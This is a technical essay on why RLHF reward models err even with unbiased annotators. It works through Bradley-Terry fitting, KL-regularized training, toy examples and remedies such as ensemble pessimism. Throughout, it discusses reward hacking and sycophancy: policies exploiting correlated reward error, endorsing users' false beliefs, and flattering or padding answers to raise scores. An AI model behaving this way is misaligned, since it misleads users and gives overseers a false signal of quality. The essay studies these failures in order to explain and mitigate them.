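# Why reward models are imperfect even with unbiased annotators, and how reward error leads to reward hacking and sycophancy

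## Reward models, unbiased annotators and reward error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT, trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two answers. Annotators make many of these choices, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to them so that it gives any answer a single score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

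The reward model's score is a stand-in for what people want, and often a poor one. Annotator error is one cause. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report that annotators run short of time and attention, cut corners when paid per item, and share common misconceptions. But in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue that an optimal reward model is "nearly impossible" to obtain even with a perfectly aligned annotator. Casper and colleagues also say that reward models can go wrong on correctly labeled data. They class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that better engineering within the method can reduce the problem but not remove it.

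The claim is surprising because the reward model learns human preferences only from the annotators' choices, so one would expect unbiased choices to produce an accurate score. Yan and colleagues found that their human annotators agreed with domain experts only about 70% of the time, and their AI annotators about 64%, but they argue that reward error would remain even if both figures rose to 100%. Whether they are right depends on what counts as an unbiased annotator and what counts as a faithful copy, and one theorem seems at first to refute them.

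### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF usually begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. A language model is a policy when treated as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to each prompt $x$, and the starting model is called the base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard steps that follow. Developers draw pairs of answers from the base policy, annotators choose the better answer in each pair, and developers fit the reward model to those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise the scores the reward model gives its answers.

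To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that an annotator prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

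The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a reward gap of zero into a coin flip and a large gap into near certainty. The reward model itself is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers adjust its parameters to minimize the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected:

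$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several chatbots. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the annotator prefers it. Suppose (the numbers from here on are invented) that the true reward of the Ramaphosa answer is 2 points higher. Then $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so about 88 annotators in 100 would choose Ramaphosa and 12 would choose Zuma. A reward model that puts the gap at only 0.5 has an average loss of 0.53 over those 100 choices. At a gap of 2 the loss falls to 0.37, and at a gap of 4 it rises to 0.50. The loss is lowest when the predicted share of annotators choosing Ramaphosa matches the observed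 share. If all 100 had chosen Ramaphosa, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened.

Once the reward model is fixed, training maximizes its score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the trained policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The penalty is there because the reward model is most trustworthy on answers like those it saw in training. The objective has an exact solution, which reinforcement learning algorithms approximate:

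$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its base probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose the base policy can give only the two answers above, Ramaphosa 30% of the time and Zuma 70%. With a learned reward gap of 2 and $\beta = 1$, the odds of Ramaphosa are multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to 76%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability rises to 96%.

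If the learned reward is the true reward plus an error, $r = r^* + e$, the exponential in the same formula splits into two factors. The second, $e^{\,e(x,y)/\beta}$, distorts the policy that the true reward would have produced. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the error favors one by a single point. The policy is then 2.7 times as likely to give the favored answer as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt has no effect.

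Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N, they draw N answers from the base policy and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. In the example, best-of-4 gives Zuma only if all four draws are Zuma, which happens 24% of the time, so it yields Ramaphosa 76% of the time, the same shift as KL-regularized training at $\beta = 1$. The usual figure for how far best-of-N moves the policy is

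$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Many papers have treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound, close to the truth when the base policy rarely gives the same answer twice. That is plausible for long answers and false for the toy case here, where the real divergence is 0.45 nats.

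Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put the two methods side by side. Both reweight the base policy toward high scores: KL-regularized training by the exponential of the reward, best-of-N by a power of the answer's rank among base answers. If some bad habit is more common among the high-scoring answers, either method will make it more common in the output. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one above, so that a larger value means more optimization.)

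### What an unbiased annotator reveals

Here, an annotator is unbiased if only the true reward affects their choice, and not an answer's length, its tone, or whether it flatters the reader. Two kinds of annotator fit this definition. The first always picks the answer with the higher true reward, and is the ideal annotator Yan and colleagues have in mind. The second makes random mistakes with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so their mistakes are common when the two answers have similar true rewards and become rarer as the difference grows.

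An annotator who makes Bradley-Terry mistakes reveals more about the true rewards than one who is always right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what can be learned from unlimited comparisons by each kind of annotator. The always-right annotator's choices reveal only the order of the answers. For example, the choices would be the same whether three answers had true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. Bradley-Terry mistakes also reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards, because the rate of mistakes on a pair depends on its gap. Best-of-N needs only the order, since it takes the highest-scoring answer, but KL-regularized training also needs the gap sizes, because it balances each gain in reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model.

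A reward model is a faithful copy of the true reward if the two differ only by a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call such reward functions equivalent and show that they imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. For example, adding 5 points to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes neither. Reward error is whatever difference remains after allowing for these constants.

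By this standard, perfect copying is possible in principle. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate the relevant theorem of Skalse and colleagues: if one knows the Bradley-Terry choice probability for every pair, one can recover the true return, meaning the total reward of a whole sequence of steps, up to an additive constant. The proof takes two lines. The sigmoid is invertible, so each probability fixes a reward gap,

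$$r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B) = \log\frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{1 - P(A \succ B \mid x)},$$

and an 88 to 12 split gives back a gap of 2. Pick any answer as the zero point, read off every other answer's gap from it, and the whole reward function for that prompt is there.

Casper and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues for the statement that many reward models can fit the feedback even with infinite data. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows that the return can be recovered but leaves its division into rewards for single steps ambiguous. Lang and colleagues point out that the optimal policy depends only on the return. In the RLHF pipeline above, the reward model also scores a whole answer at once, so the return and the reward are the same number.

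In principle, a reward model can faithfully copy an unbiased annotator, given enough comparisons from one whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. But Skalse and colleagues stress that the theorem depends on infinite data, with each pair compared many times, and on the exact form of the mistakes. It also assumes that annotators see everything relevant and that a single true reward lies behind all their choices. The claim that no reward model can copy an unbiased annotator can therefore hold only where practice departs from these conditions, which can happen in five ways.

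Finite data make reward estimates noisy. Even a hundred annotators judging the South Africa pair would typically misestimate the gap by about 0.3 points, and no real project collects that many judgments on every pair. Coverage is also poor. The answers people compared may not represent those the trained policy later gives, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Limits in the model and its training can also prevent it from fitting even the choices it has. Yan and colleagues attribute the errors they found in a toy problem with an ideal annotator to poor coverage and what they call disturbances in training. Annotators may also lack information, since an honest annotator who sees only part of what the model did will judge only that part. Finally, projects pool the preferences of people who disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in well-known RLHF projects, and they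 object that current methods treat disagreement between people as random error by one person, so the majority view wins.

When annotators lack information or their differing preferences are pooled, they are "unbiased" only in a loose sense, because their choices don't depend solely on a single true reward for the full answer. Both cases are included here because each annotator can be honest and careful and the reward model will still be wrong.

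### Three things called noise

Papers on RLHF use the word "noise" for at least three things, and conflating them causes much confusion about the claim.

Label noise is a property of the data and consists of random mistakes in individual comparisons, like the 12 votes for Zuma. More data averages it out, and in Bradley-Terry form it even carries information. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper on how annotators' temporary conditions affect their choices, notes that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label corruption. But if systematic mistakes push the labels consistently in one direction, the paper says, the reward model learns that bias and cannot distinguish it from a real preference.

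Random reward error is a property of the fitted model, which scores some answers too high and others too low, with no pattern related to the answers themselves. Some of the optimization against such a score is wasted, because it favors answers that score too high by chance. But as long as the error is independent of the true reward, a better answer is still more likely to score higher, so neither best-of-N nor the KL-regularized solution can push the average true reward below where it started.

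Correlated reward error is error that varies with a feature of the answers, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. The guarantee fails for this kind of error because a policy can produce more of the feature on every prompt and raise its score each time, whether or not the answers improve.

The clearest evidence on how much this matters comes from a neighboring field, where a program checks answers instead of a learned reward model. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers. They call an error random if it depends on nothing about the question or response except whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response. In one experiment they report, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on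 a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

Random error is not always so mild. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped. The analogy with learned reward models is also loose, because a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so even its patternless errors do not average out over repeated attempts. Still, the pattern of the errors seems likely to matter more than their rate for reward models too, because this follows from what a policy is able to learn.

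Not every reward error does harm. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) define reward error as any disagreement between the score used in training and the true reward. They prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that some errors hardly matter, for instance because the policy almost never gives the misscored answers, and that others help by lowering the scores of mediocre answers on which training would otherwise stall.

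Correlated reward error can arise even when labels are unbiased. Casper and colleagues give the example of a base policy whose answers tend to sound more confident when they are correct. An annotator who cares only about correctness will then choose confident answers more often, and the reward model will learn to reward confidence. Each label is correct, but the comparisons cover too few confident wrong answers for the model to separate confidence from correctness.

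### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking happens when a policy earns more learned reward through reward error instead of through better answers. It doesn't require cunning. In the confidence example, ordinary training toward a higher score is enough to make the policy sound surer than it should. If this continues, the learned reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

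Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues measure it on prompts that convey a false belief, whether the user asserts it or assumes it in a question, as when someone asks why all the experts lie about climate change. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses the belief, and a policy's sycophancy is its average score. The measure therefore leaves out mistakes that a model would make when the user hasn't signaled a false belief.

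Whether sycophancy counts as reward hacking depends on the annotators. If they prefer agreement to correction, a reward model that favors agreement matches their preferences accurately, and the fault is in the preferences. Shapira and colleagues analyze this case. If the annotators are unbiased and the true reward favors correction, any sycophancy that training adds because it raises the score is reward hacking, and it must come from correlated reward error. Such error could arise because users are often right, so the answers that agree with them are often the better ones in a typical set of comparisons. A reward model trained on few examples of confidently mistaken users may then reward agreement itself.

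## An imperfect reward model from a perfect annotator

The easiest way to see whether reward error can arise without annotator error is to look at a problem where the annotator makes no mistakes. Yan and colleagues set one up with 8 prompts and 8 possible answers, much like one in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). Answer 1 is right for prompt 1, answer 2 for prompt 2 and so on, so the true rewards form a grid with the right answers on its diagonal. For each prompt, an ideal annotator compares the right answer with two of the seven wrong ones, drawn at random, and picks the right answer both times.

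That makes 16 comparisons out of a possible 224, since each of the 8 prompts has 8 answers, which form 28 pairs. The 16 comparisons involve 3 answers per prompt, or 24 of the 64 cells in the grid. The annotator never looks at the other 40 cells, which are all wrong answers.

Yan and colleagues fitted a reward model to these comparisons. They then trained a small neural network as the policy, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. They report that both the reward model and the policy "deviate significantly from the optimal", but they show this in a picture and give no number for the error. They attribute the deviation to poor coverage and disturbances in training, but don't specify the disturbances or how much each cause contributes. However, the problem is small enough to work through by hand.

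### What 16 correct labels leave open

Suppose the reward model is a plain table with one adjustable score per cell, the simplification that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) use in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. If the annotator prefers answer $w$ to answer $l$, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the logistic loss changes exactly two scores:

$$r_w \leftarrow r_w + \alpha\,\sigma(r_l - r_w), \qquad r_l \leftarrow r_l - \alpha\,\sigma(r_l - r_w).$$

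Training on a comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. A cell that appears in no comparison gets no gradient, so it keeps its initial score however long training lasts.

Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal starting scores, the differences between answers' scores are proportional to the differences in their wins minus losses. In the toy problem, the right answer has two wins, the two tested wrong answers have one loss each, and the five untested wrong answers have no wins or losses. If every score starts at zero, the scores after one step are in the ratio 2 to −1 to 0. The right answer ranks first, but the untested wrong answers rank above the tested ones, although all seven are equally wrong.

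More training widens the reward gaps in this pattern. Because the annotator never errs, a wider gap between a winner and a loser always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. The gap grows more slowly as it widens (once it is wide, doubling the training time adds only about 0.7 points), but it never stops growing. The table below shows three points in training. Its last column applies the KL-regularized solution, with $\beta = 1$, to a base policy that gives all eight answers equally often.

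| Gap between right and tested wrong answer | Right answer | Each untested wrong answer | Each tested wrong answer | Policy's chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 56% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 91% |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | −4 | 99.8% |

A reward model's score can be a decent training target without matching the true reward closely. Down the table, the policy improves even as the reward model becomes a worse copy of the true reward, with the spurious difference between two kinds of wrong answer growing from 1 point to 4.

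If annotators make Bradley-Terry mistakes, this problem does not arise on pairs that many people compare, because the observed split determines the gap. On rarely compared pairs, the problem gets worse. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of the first answer with the second, but only one of the first with the third. That single comparison favors the first answer with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27. In either case, the best-fitting gap is infinite in favor of the winner. If the third answer wins, a policy that optimizes hard enough settles on it, even though its true reward is 0.

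Developers usually limit such runaway gaps by stopping training early. When Zhu and colleagues trained neural reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, the loss on test comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead prevents infinite gaps by adding a penalty to the loss. Both methods help limit the size of the scores, but they add no information about an untested cell. Stopping early also keeps the reward model closer to its starting scores.

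A table with equal starting scores never ranks a wrong answer first, so Yan and colleagues' policy must fail because of something the table lacks. A neural network starts with random scores, so an untested wrong answer may start above the right one. A network also shares parameters between cells, so an update for one prompt changes the scores for others. In language, this sharing lets a reward model score answers that were not in its training data. In the toy problem, the prompts and answers are arbitrary labels that don't resemble one another, so the changes are accidental. These changes are presumably among the "disturbances" that Yan and colleagues mean.

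### From the grid to language

The toy problem shows that an ideal annotator doesn't guarantee a good reward model. It doesn't prove that a good one is out of reach, and "nearly impossible" is much too strong when the annotator answered only 16 questions about a grid of 64 cells. With 56 questions, the annotator could compare each right answer with all seven wrong ones, which would cover every cell. In the table version, all the wrong answers to a prompt would then get the same score. The size of the gap between right and wrong answers would still be arbitrary, but the order is enough for a policy because each prompt has only one right answer.

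A policy can still succeed when the data is sparse. In the version that Xu and colleagues built, the reward model also overrated some untested answers, but PPO still learned the optimal policy, which they attribute to the KL penalty. With this penalty, an answer that the base policy rarely gives becomes common only if the reward model overrates it by a large amount, and an answer that the base policy never gives keeps a probability of zero. Xu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a reward model. This did not help, and in one case DPO raised the probability of an untested answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The comparisons themselves leave out some answers, and this gap affects any model fitted to them.

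Toy simulations like this one may also exaggerate. *3D-Properties* (2024), an earlier DPO paper that shares several authors with Yan and colleagues' paper, uses a similar simulation and says it amplifies effects that are weaker in real language models. The toy trains on the same few comparisons repeatedly, whereas real projects use each comparison only a few times.

The shortage of comparisons carries over to language, where it is far worse. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers to a single prompt. UltraFeedback, one of the larger public preference datasets, has 336,820 comparisons. Annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so a trained policy will almost always give answers that no annotator has judged. Yan and colleagues point out that real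 data, unlike their toy example, also don't cover every prompt.

The reward model's usefulness therefore depends on how well it extrapolates. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) lists this extrapolation as one of two approximations that RLHF relies on. Similar answers often deserve similar scores, and a reward model built from a language model starts out with a good representation of which answers are similar. The reward models that Yan and colleagues later trained on real data picked the preferred answer in about 75% of test comparisons, whereas a lookup table would get 50% on answers it didn't contain.

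This is far better than chance but still leaves plenty of room for error. *reWordBench* (2025) found that changing only a few words of the input could reverse a top-ranked reward model's preference between two answers. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input. It attributes this mainly to training that makes the sizes of the network's internal representations vary too widely. This variation may be a real-world counterpart of the disturbances in the toy example.

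Initialization also affects reward models for language. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons from different base models. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own Gemma and Llama reward models with identical data and settings, and tracked how each ranked words about relationships and words about personal achievement. The difference between the two models' rankings was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference leveled off but did not disappear, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000.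 A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

These tests used one-word answers, so it is hard to say how much the base model affects the score of a full-length answer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) offers some evidence from longer text. It reports that reward models rate the output of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of their training data. This preference doesn't come from the annotators. It looks like the same effect as in the table's unseen cells, where the scores depend on the model's starting point because the data don't determine them.

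### Training against several reward models at once

If initialization decides the score of an untested answer, then reward models with different initializations should disagree about it, and developers can use the disagreement as a warning. This is the idea behind Yan and colleagues' remedy. They choose one nominal reward model $\hat r$, their best guess at the true reward, and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of alternatives. Writing $J(\pi; r)$ for the usual KL-penalized objective under reward $r$, they maximize

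$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \lambda\, J(\pi; \hat r) + (1-\lambda)\, \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi; r).$$

This objective is standard RLHF at $\lambda = 1$ and optimizes only for the worst case at $\lambda = 0$. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had already tried taking the lowest score in an ensemble, and such pessimism has theoretical guarantees when the data include enough comparisons of a good answer. Yan and colleagues blend the two terms because they expect training on the worst case alone to make the policy too conservative and to depend heavily on a good choice of alternatives.

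An invented example shows the effect on a single prompt. The nominal model gives the right answer 2 and an untested wrong answer 3, so standard training would favor the wrong one. Three alternatives score the right answer 2, 1.5 and 2.5, and the wrong answer −1, 0 and 1. If one takes the minimum answer by answer and sets $\lambda = 0.4$, the right answer's blended score is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1.7$ and the wrong answer's is $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times (-1) = 0.6$. (Strictly, the formula selects the one alternative under which the policy does worst overall. In their experiments Yan and colleagues appear to take the minimum for each answer, which is at least as pessimistic.)

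In the toy problem, Yan and colleagues trained three additional reward models on the same 16 comparisons with different random seeds and set $\lambda$ to 0.4. PPO then found the optimal policy. This makes sense if the overestimates come mostly from random initialization. If each model wrongly ranked a particular untested answer first one time in ten, and their errors were independent, all three would do so together only one time in a thousand. Outside a toy problem, models trained on the same data are unlikely to be that independent, and Yan and colleagues concede that their method cannot help where every reward model makes the same mistake.

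The result also undercuts the more pessimistic reading of the paper's argument. The policy is correct even though the annotator and the 16 comparisons are the same and the individual reward models are just as flawed.

### The remedy on Llama-3-8B

In larger experiments from 2024, Yan and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. These experiments test the method, not the claim about perfect annotators, because the labels came from ordinary annotators. Yan and colleagues trained the reward models on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 annotated, and on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 comparisons made to train helpful and harmless assistants.

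The agreement rates of about 70% for people and 64% for AI show how far real labels are from ideal, though they come from separate small checks that used other data. For the human figure, trained in-house experts and annotators hired from the public judged the same 209 pairs of answers, marking the first as better, the same or worse. They agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so in most disagreements only one group saw a difference. Leaving out the "same" verdicts raises agreement to 77%. For the AI figure, GPT-4 judged 85 pairs that the team had picked mostly because the experts and the hired annotators disagreed about them. It agreed with the experts on 64% and with the hired annotators on 44%. Because these pairs were harder to judge, the gap between 70% and 64% doesn't show that AI annotators are worse.

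To avoid training many separate reward models, Yan and colleagues attached five scoring heads to one shared network and trained each head on a different fifth of the data. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. The nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation, which they interpret as the most confident head. That interpretation is shaky because their loss pushes every standard deviation toward zero whether or not the mean is accurate. The heads also learn from the predictions of a previously trained ordinary reward model, so they probably inherit some of its errors. But the targets they learn from are bounded, which prevents reward gaps from growing without limit as they do in the toy problem.

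They ran PPO for 800 steps at six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and tested the policies on 16 benchmark scores covering science questions, arithmetic, reading, common sense and similar skills. They report that accuracy after 200 steps was 0.99% higher than with standard RLHF at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 1.40% higher at $\lambda = 0.6$. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42% and 2.03%.

These percentages are relative. In percentage points, the 800-step gain at $\lambda = 0.4$ averages about 1.1 over the 15 scores that measure accuracy. About two-fifths of the relative gain comes from a single benchmark, GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. The untrained model scored 33.2% on it, standard RLHF lowered this to 31.5%, and the blended objective raised it to 36.2%. Over all 15 scores, standard RLHF raised the average by only about 0.2 points.

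The evidence that blending beats pure pessimism is weak. In the accuracies Yan and colleagues report, the pure worst case ($\lambda = 0$) gained 1.0 points over standard RLHF after 800 steps, about the same as $\lambda = 0.4$, though blending looked better after 200 steps. They give one figure per setting with no spread across runs, and there are signs of noise. The untrained model should be the same in both tables, but its score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, is 61.7 in the 200-step table and 64.9 in the 800-step table. Also, the benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, while the reward models learned what annotators prefer. A policy could hack its reward by flattering users or padding its answers without scoring lower on most of these tests.

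Yan and colleagues also tested whether it is worse to score answers too high or too low. They trained one policy on the highest of the five heads' scores and another on the lowest, for 1,000 steps each. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and worse on 3, with one tie. On some tests it improved more slowly at first, but it kept improving while the other began to decline. A policy trained on the average of the heads' scores fell in between. Because 7 of the 16 scores are variants of just three benchmarks, the 12 to 3 result is less decisive than it looks, but the direction is believable.

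They suggest this happens because most prompts have many good answers, so missing one does little harm, while pursuing a bad one can ruin the policy. They say this explanation still needs testing, but the KL-regularized formula supports it. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally good and equally likely answers, and $\beta = 1$. If the reward model scores one of them 5 points too low, that answer's probability drops from 1% to almost nothing, and the other 99 barely change. If it scores one of them 5 points too high, that answer's probability rises to 60%. A bad answer that scored 5 points above the other 99 would also reach 60%, so most of the policy's outputs would be bad.

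In the last experiment, Yan and colleagues removed all information from the reward. They trained for 200 steps with each head's score replaced by a fresh random draw from a standard normal distribution. For comparison, they trained one policy on the lowest of the five random scores and another on a constant reward of zero. Nearly all benchmark results fell. They fell most with random rewards, less with the lowest of five, and least with the constant reward. This is consistent with the finding that a policy can learn well when 40% of its rewards are flipped, because flipped rewards still carry some information about which answers are correct.

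A constant reward $c$ does so little damage because it gives the policy no direction in which to move. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt always sum to 1, so the average reward is $c$ whatever the policy does, and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, c \;=\; c\, \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

The same is true in PPO, which updates the policy using each answer's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the prediction of a second network, the critic. Once the critic has learned to predict $c$, every advantage is zero. Early in training the critic's predictions are off, so the policy drifts a little until the KL penalty pulls it back. This drift probably explains the small decline. The effects of random rewards also cancel out on average, but each batch pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction.

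Taking the lowest of five random scores helps because it narrows their spread. The lowest of five draws has a standard deviation of about 0.67 instead of 1. Its average also drops to about −1.16, but this shift affects all answers alike and so doesn't change the policy. Yan and colleagues see the narrower spread as a strength of their method because it brings an unreliable reward closer to a harmless constant. But part of the gains on Llama-3-8B may come simply from a weaker reward signal, which makes the policy optimize less. Training with a single reward model and a stronger KL penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from weaker optimization alone, but their comparisons don't include this.

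## How much comparison data is enough

In the toy problem, 40 more questions would have covered every cell. Comparisons can't cover all of language, so developers hope that collecting more of them will make the reward model extrapolate better. Two theorems show limits to this approach even when annotators are unbiased. One shows that a reward model can become very accurate on the pairs annotators compare while a policy that follows it keeps choosing a bad answer. The other puts an upper limit on the true reward that any policy can gain from a given number of comparisons, even if every label is correct.

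### Accuracy on the pairs in the data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, start from assumptions that favor the reward model. Annotators make Bradley-Terry mistakes and no others. The true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer,

$$r^*(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta^*$ the list of weights. In a language model, the features could be the numbers in its last internal layer. Developers then have to learn only $d$ weights instead of a separate score for every answer, and a single comparison is informative about all the answers that share its features.

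They estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the usual logistic loss. After $n$ comparisons, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the bound on the error. The constant $C$ grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows, because when two responses differ greatly in reward, annotators almost always choose the same one, and their choices then reveal little about the size of the difference.

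The subscript $\Sigma$ matters most here, because it determines which errors count:

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{estimated reward gap on pair } i - \text{true reward gap on pair } i\big)^2.$$

The norm is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the reward gap over the pairs that annotators compared. A large error about some feature doesn't affect the norm if no compared pair differs on that feature, and barely affects it if only one pair in 10,000 does. The theorem therefore guarantees accuracy on pairs like those in the data, but training moves the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, which may look quite different.

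### A policy that keeps choosing the wrong answer

Zhu and colleagues show how much this can matter in an example with one prompt and four answers. The reward depends on two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Annotators compare answer A with answer B $n-1$ times and B with C once. They never see D, the best answer.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimate if C beats B | Estimate if B beats C |
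|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last two columns show the maximum likelihood estimates for large $n$. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them determine its weight. C and D also differ only in that feature, so the reward model learns that D is 0.1 better than C even though no annotator has judged D. This is the kind of extrapolation developers hope for.

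The weight of the first feature depends entirely on the single comparison between B and C. As in the earlier three-answer example, the answer that is worse by one point wins with probability 0.27. The estimated gap then grows, here until the weights reach the limit that Zhu and colleagues set on their size. If B wins, A scores highest, and a policy that takes the highest-scoring answer loses a full point by choosing A over D.

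Since this happens in about 27% of datasets, the expected loss is at least about 0.27 for large $n$. Zhu and colleagues prove a more cautious bound of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. Yet the error in the theorem's norm shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The first weight is off by 2.36, but only one of the $n$ comparisons depends on that weight, so it adds $2.36/\sqrt{n}$ to the norm. With 10,000 comparisons that is 0.024, and the policy still loses a full point.

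More data would fix the problem if annotators kept comparing B with C in some fixed share of cases. In their 2024 follow-up on data smoothing, Zhu and colleagues restate the standard result that the estimate converges to the true reward as data grows, provided there are finitely many answers and the way of drawing pairs stays fixed. The failure requires a pair that stays rare however large the dataset grows. They defend this setup as a simple model of high-dimensional data, in which there are about as many things to learn as there are comparisons, and coverage is uneven. That seems to describe language fairly well, because a larger dataset brings in new topics and kinds of answer, some of which will again appear only once or twice.

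### Scoring by a lower confidence bound

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyze is pessimism, which means scoring each answer by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. For a single prompt, the pessimistic score is

$$\hat\theta\cdot(\phi(y) - v) \;-\; f_n\,\|\phi(y) - v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Here $v$ is the feature vector of a reference answer, which is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The first term is the estimated difference in reward between the answer and the reference. The second term penalizes uncertainty about that difference. It multiplies $f_n$, the error bound from the theorem above, by a coverage factor that is large when few compared pairs differ in the way the answer and the reference do.

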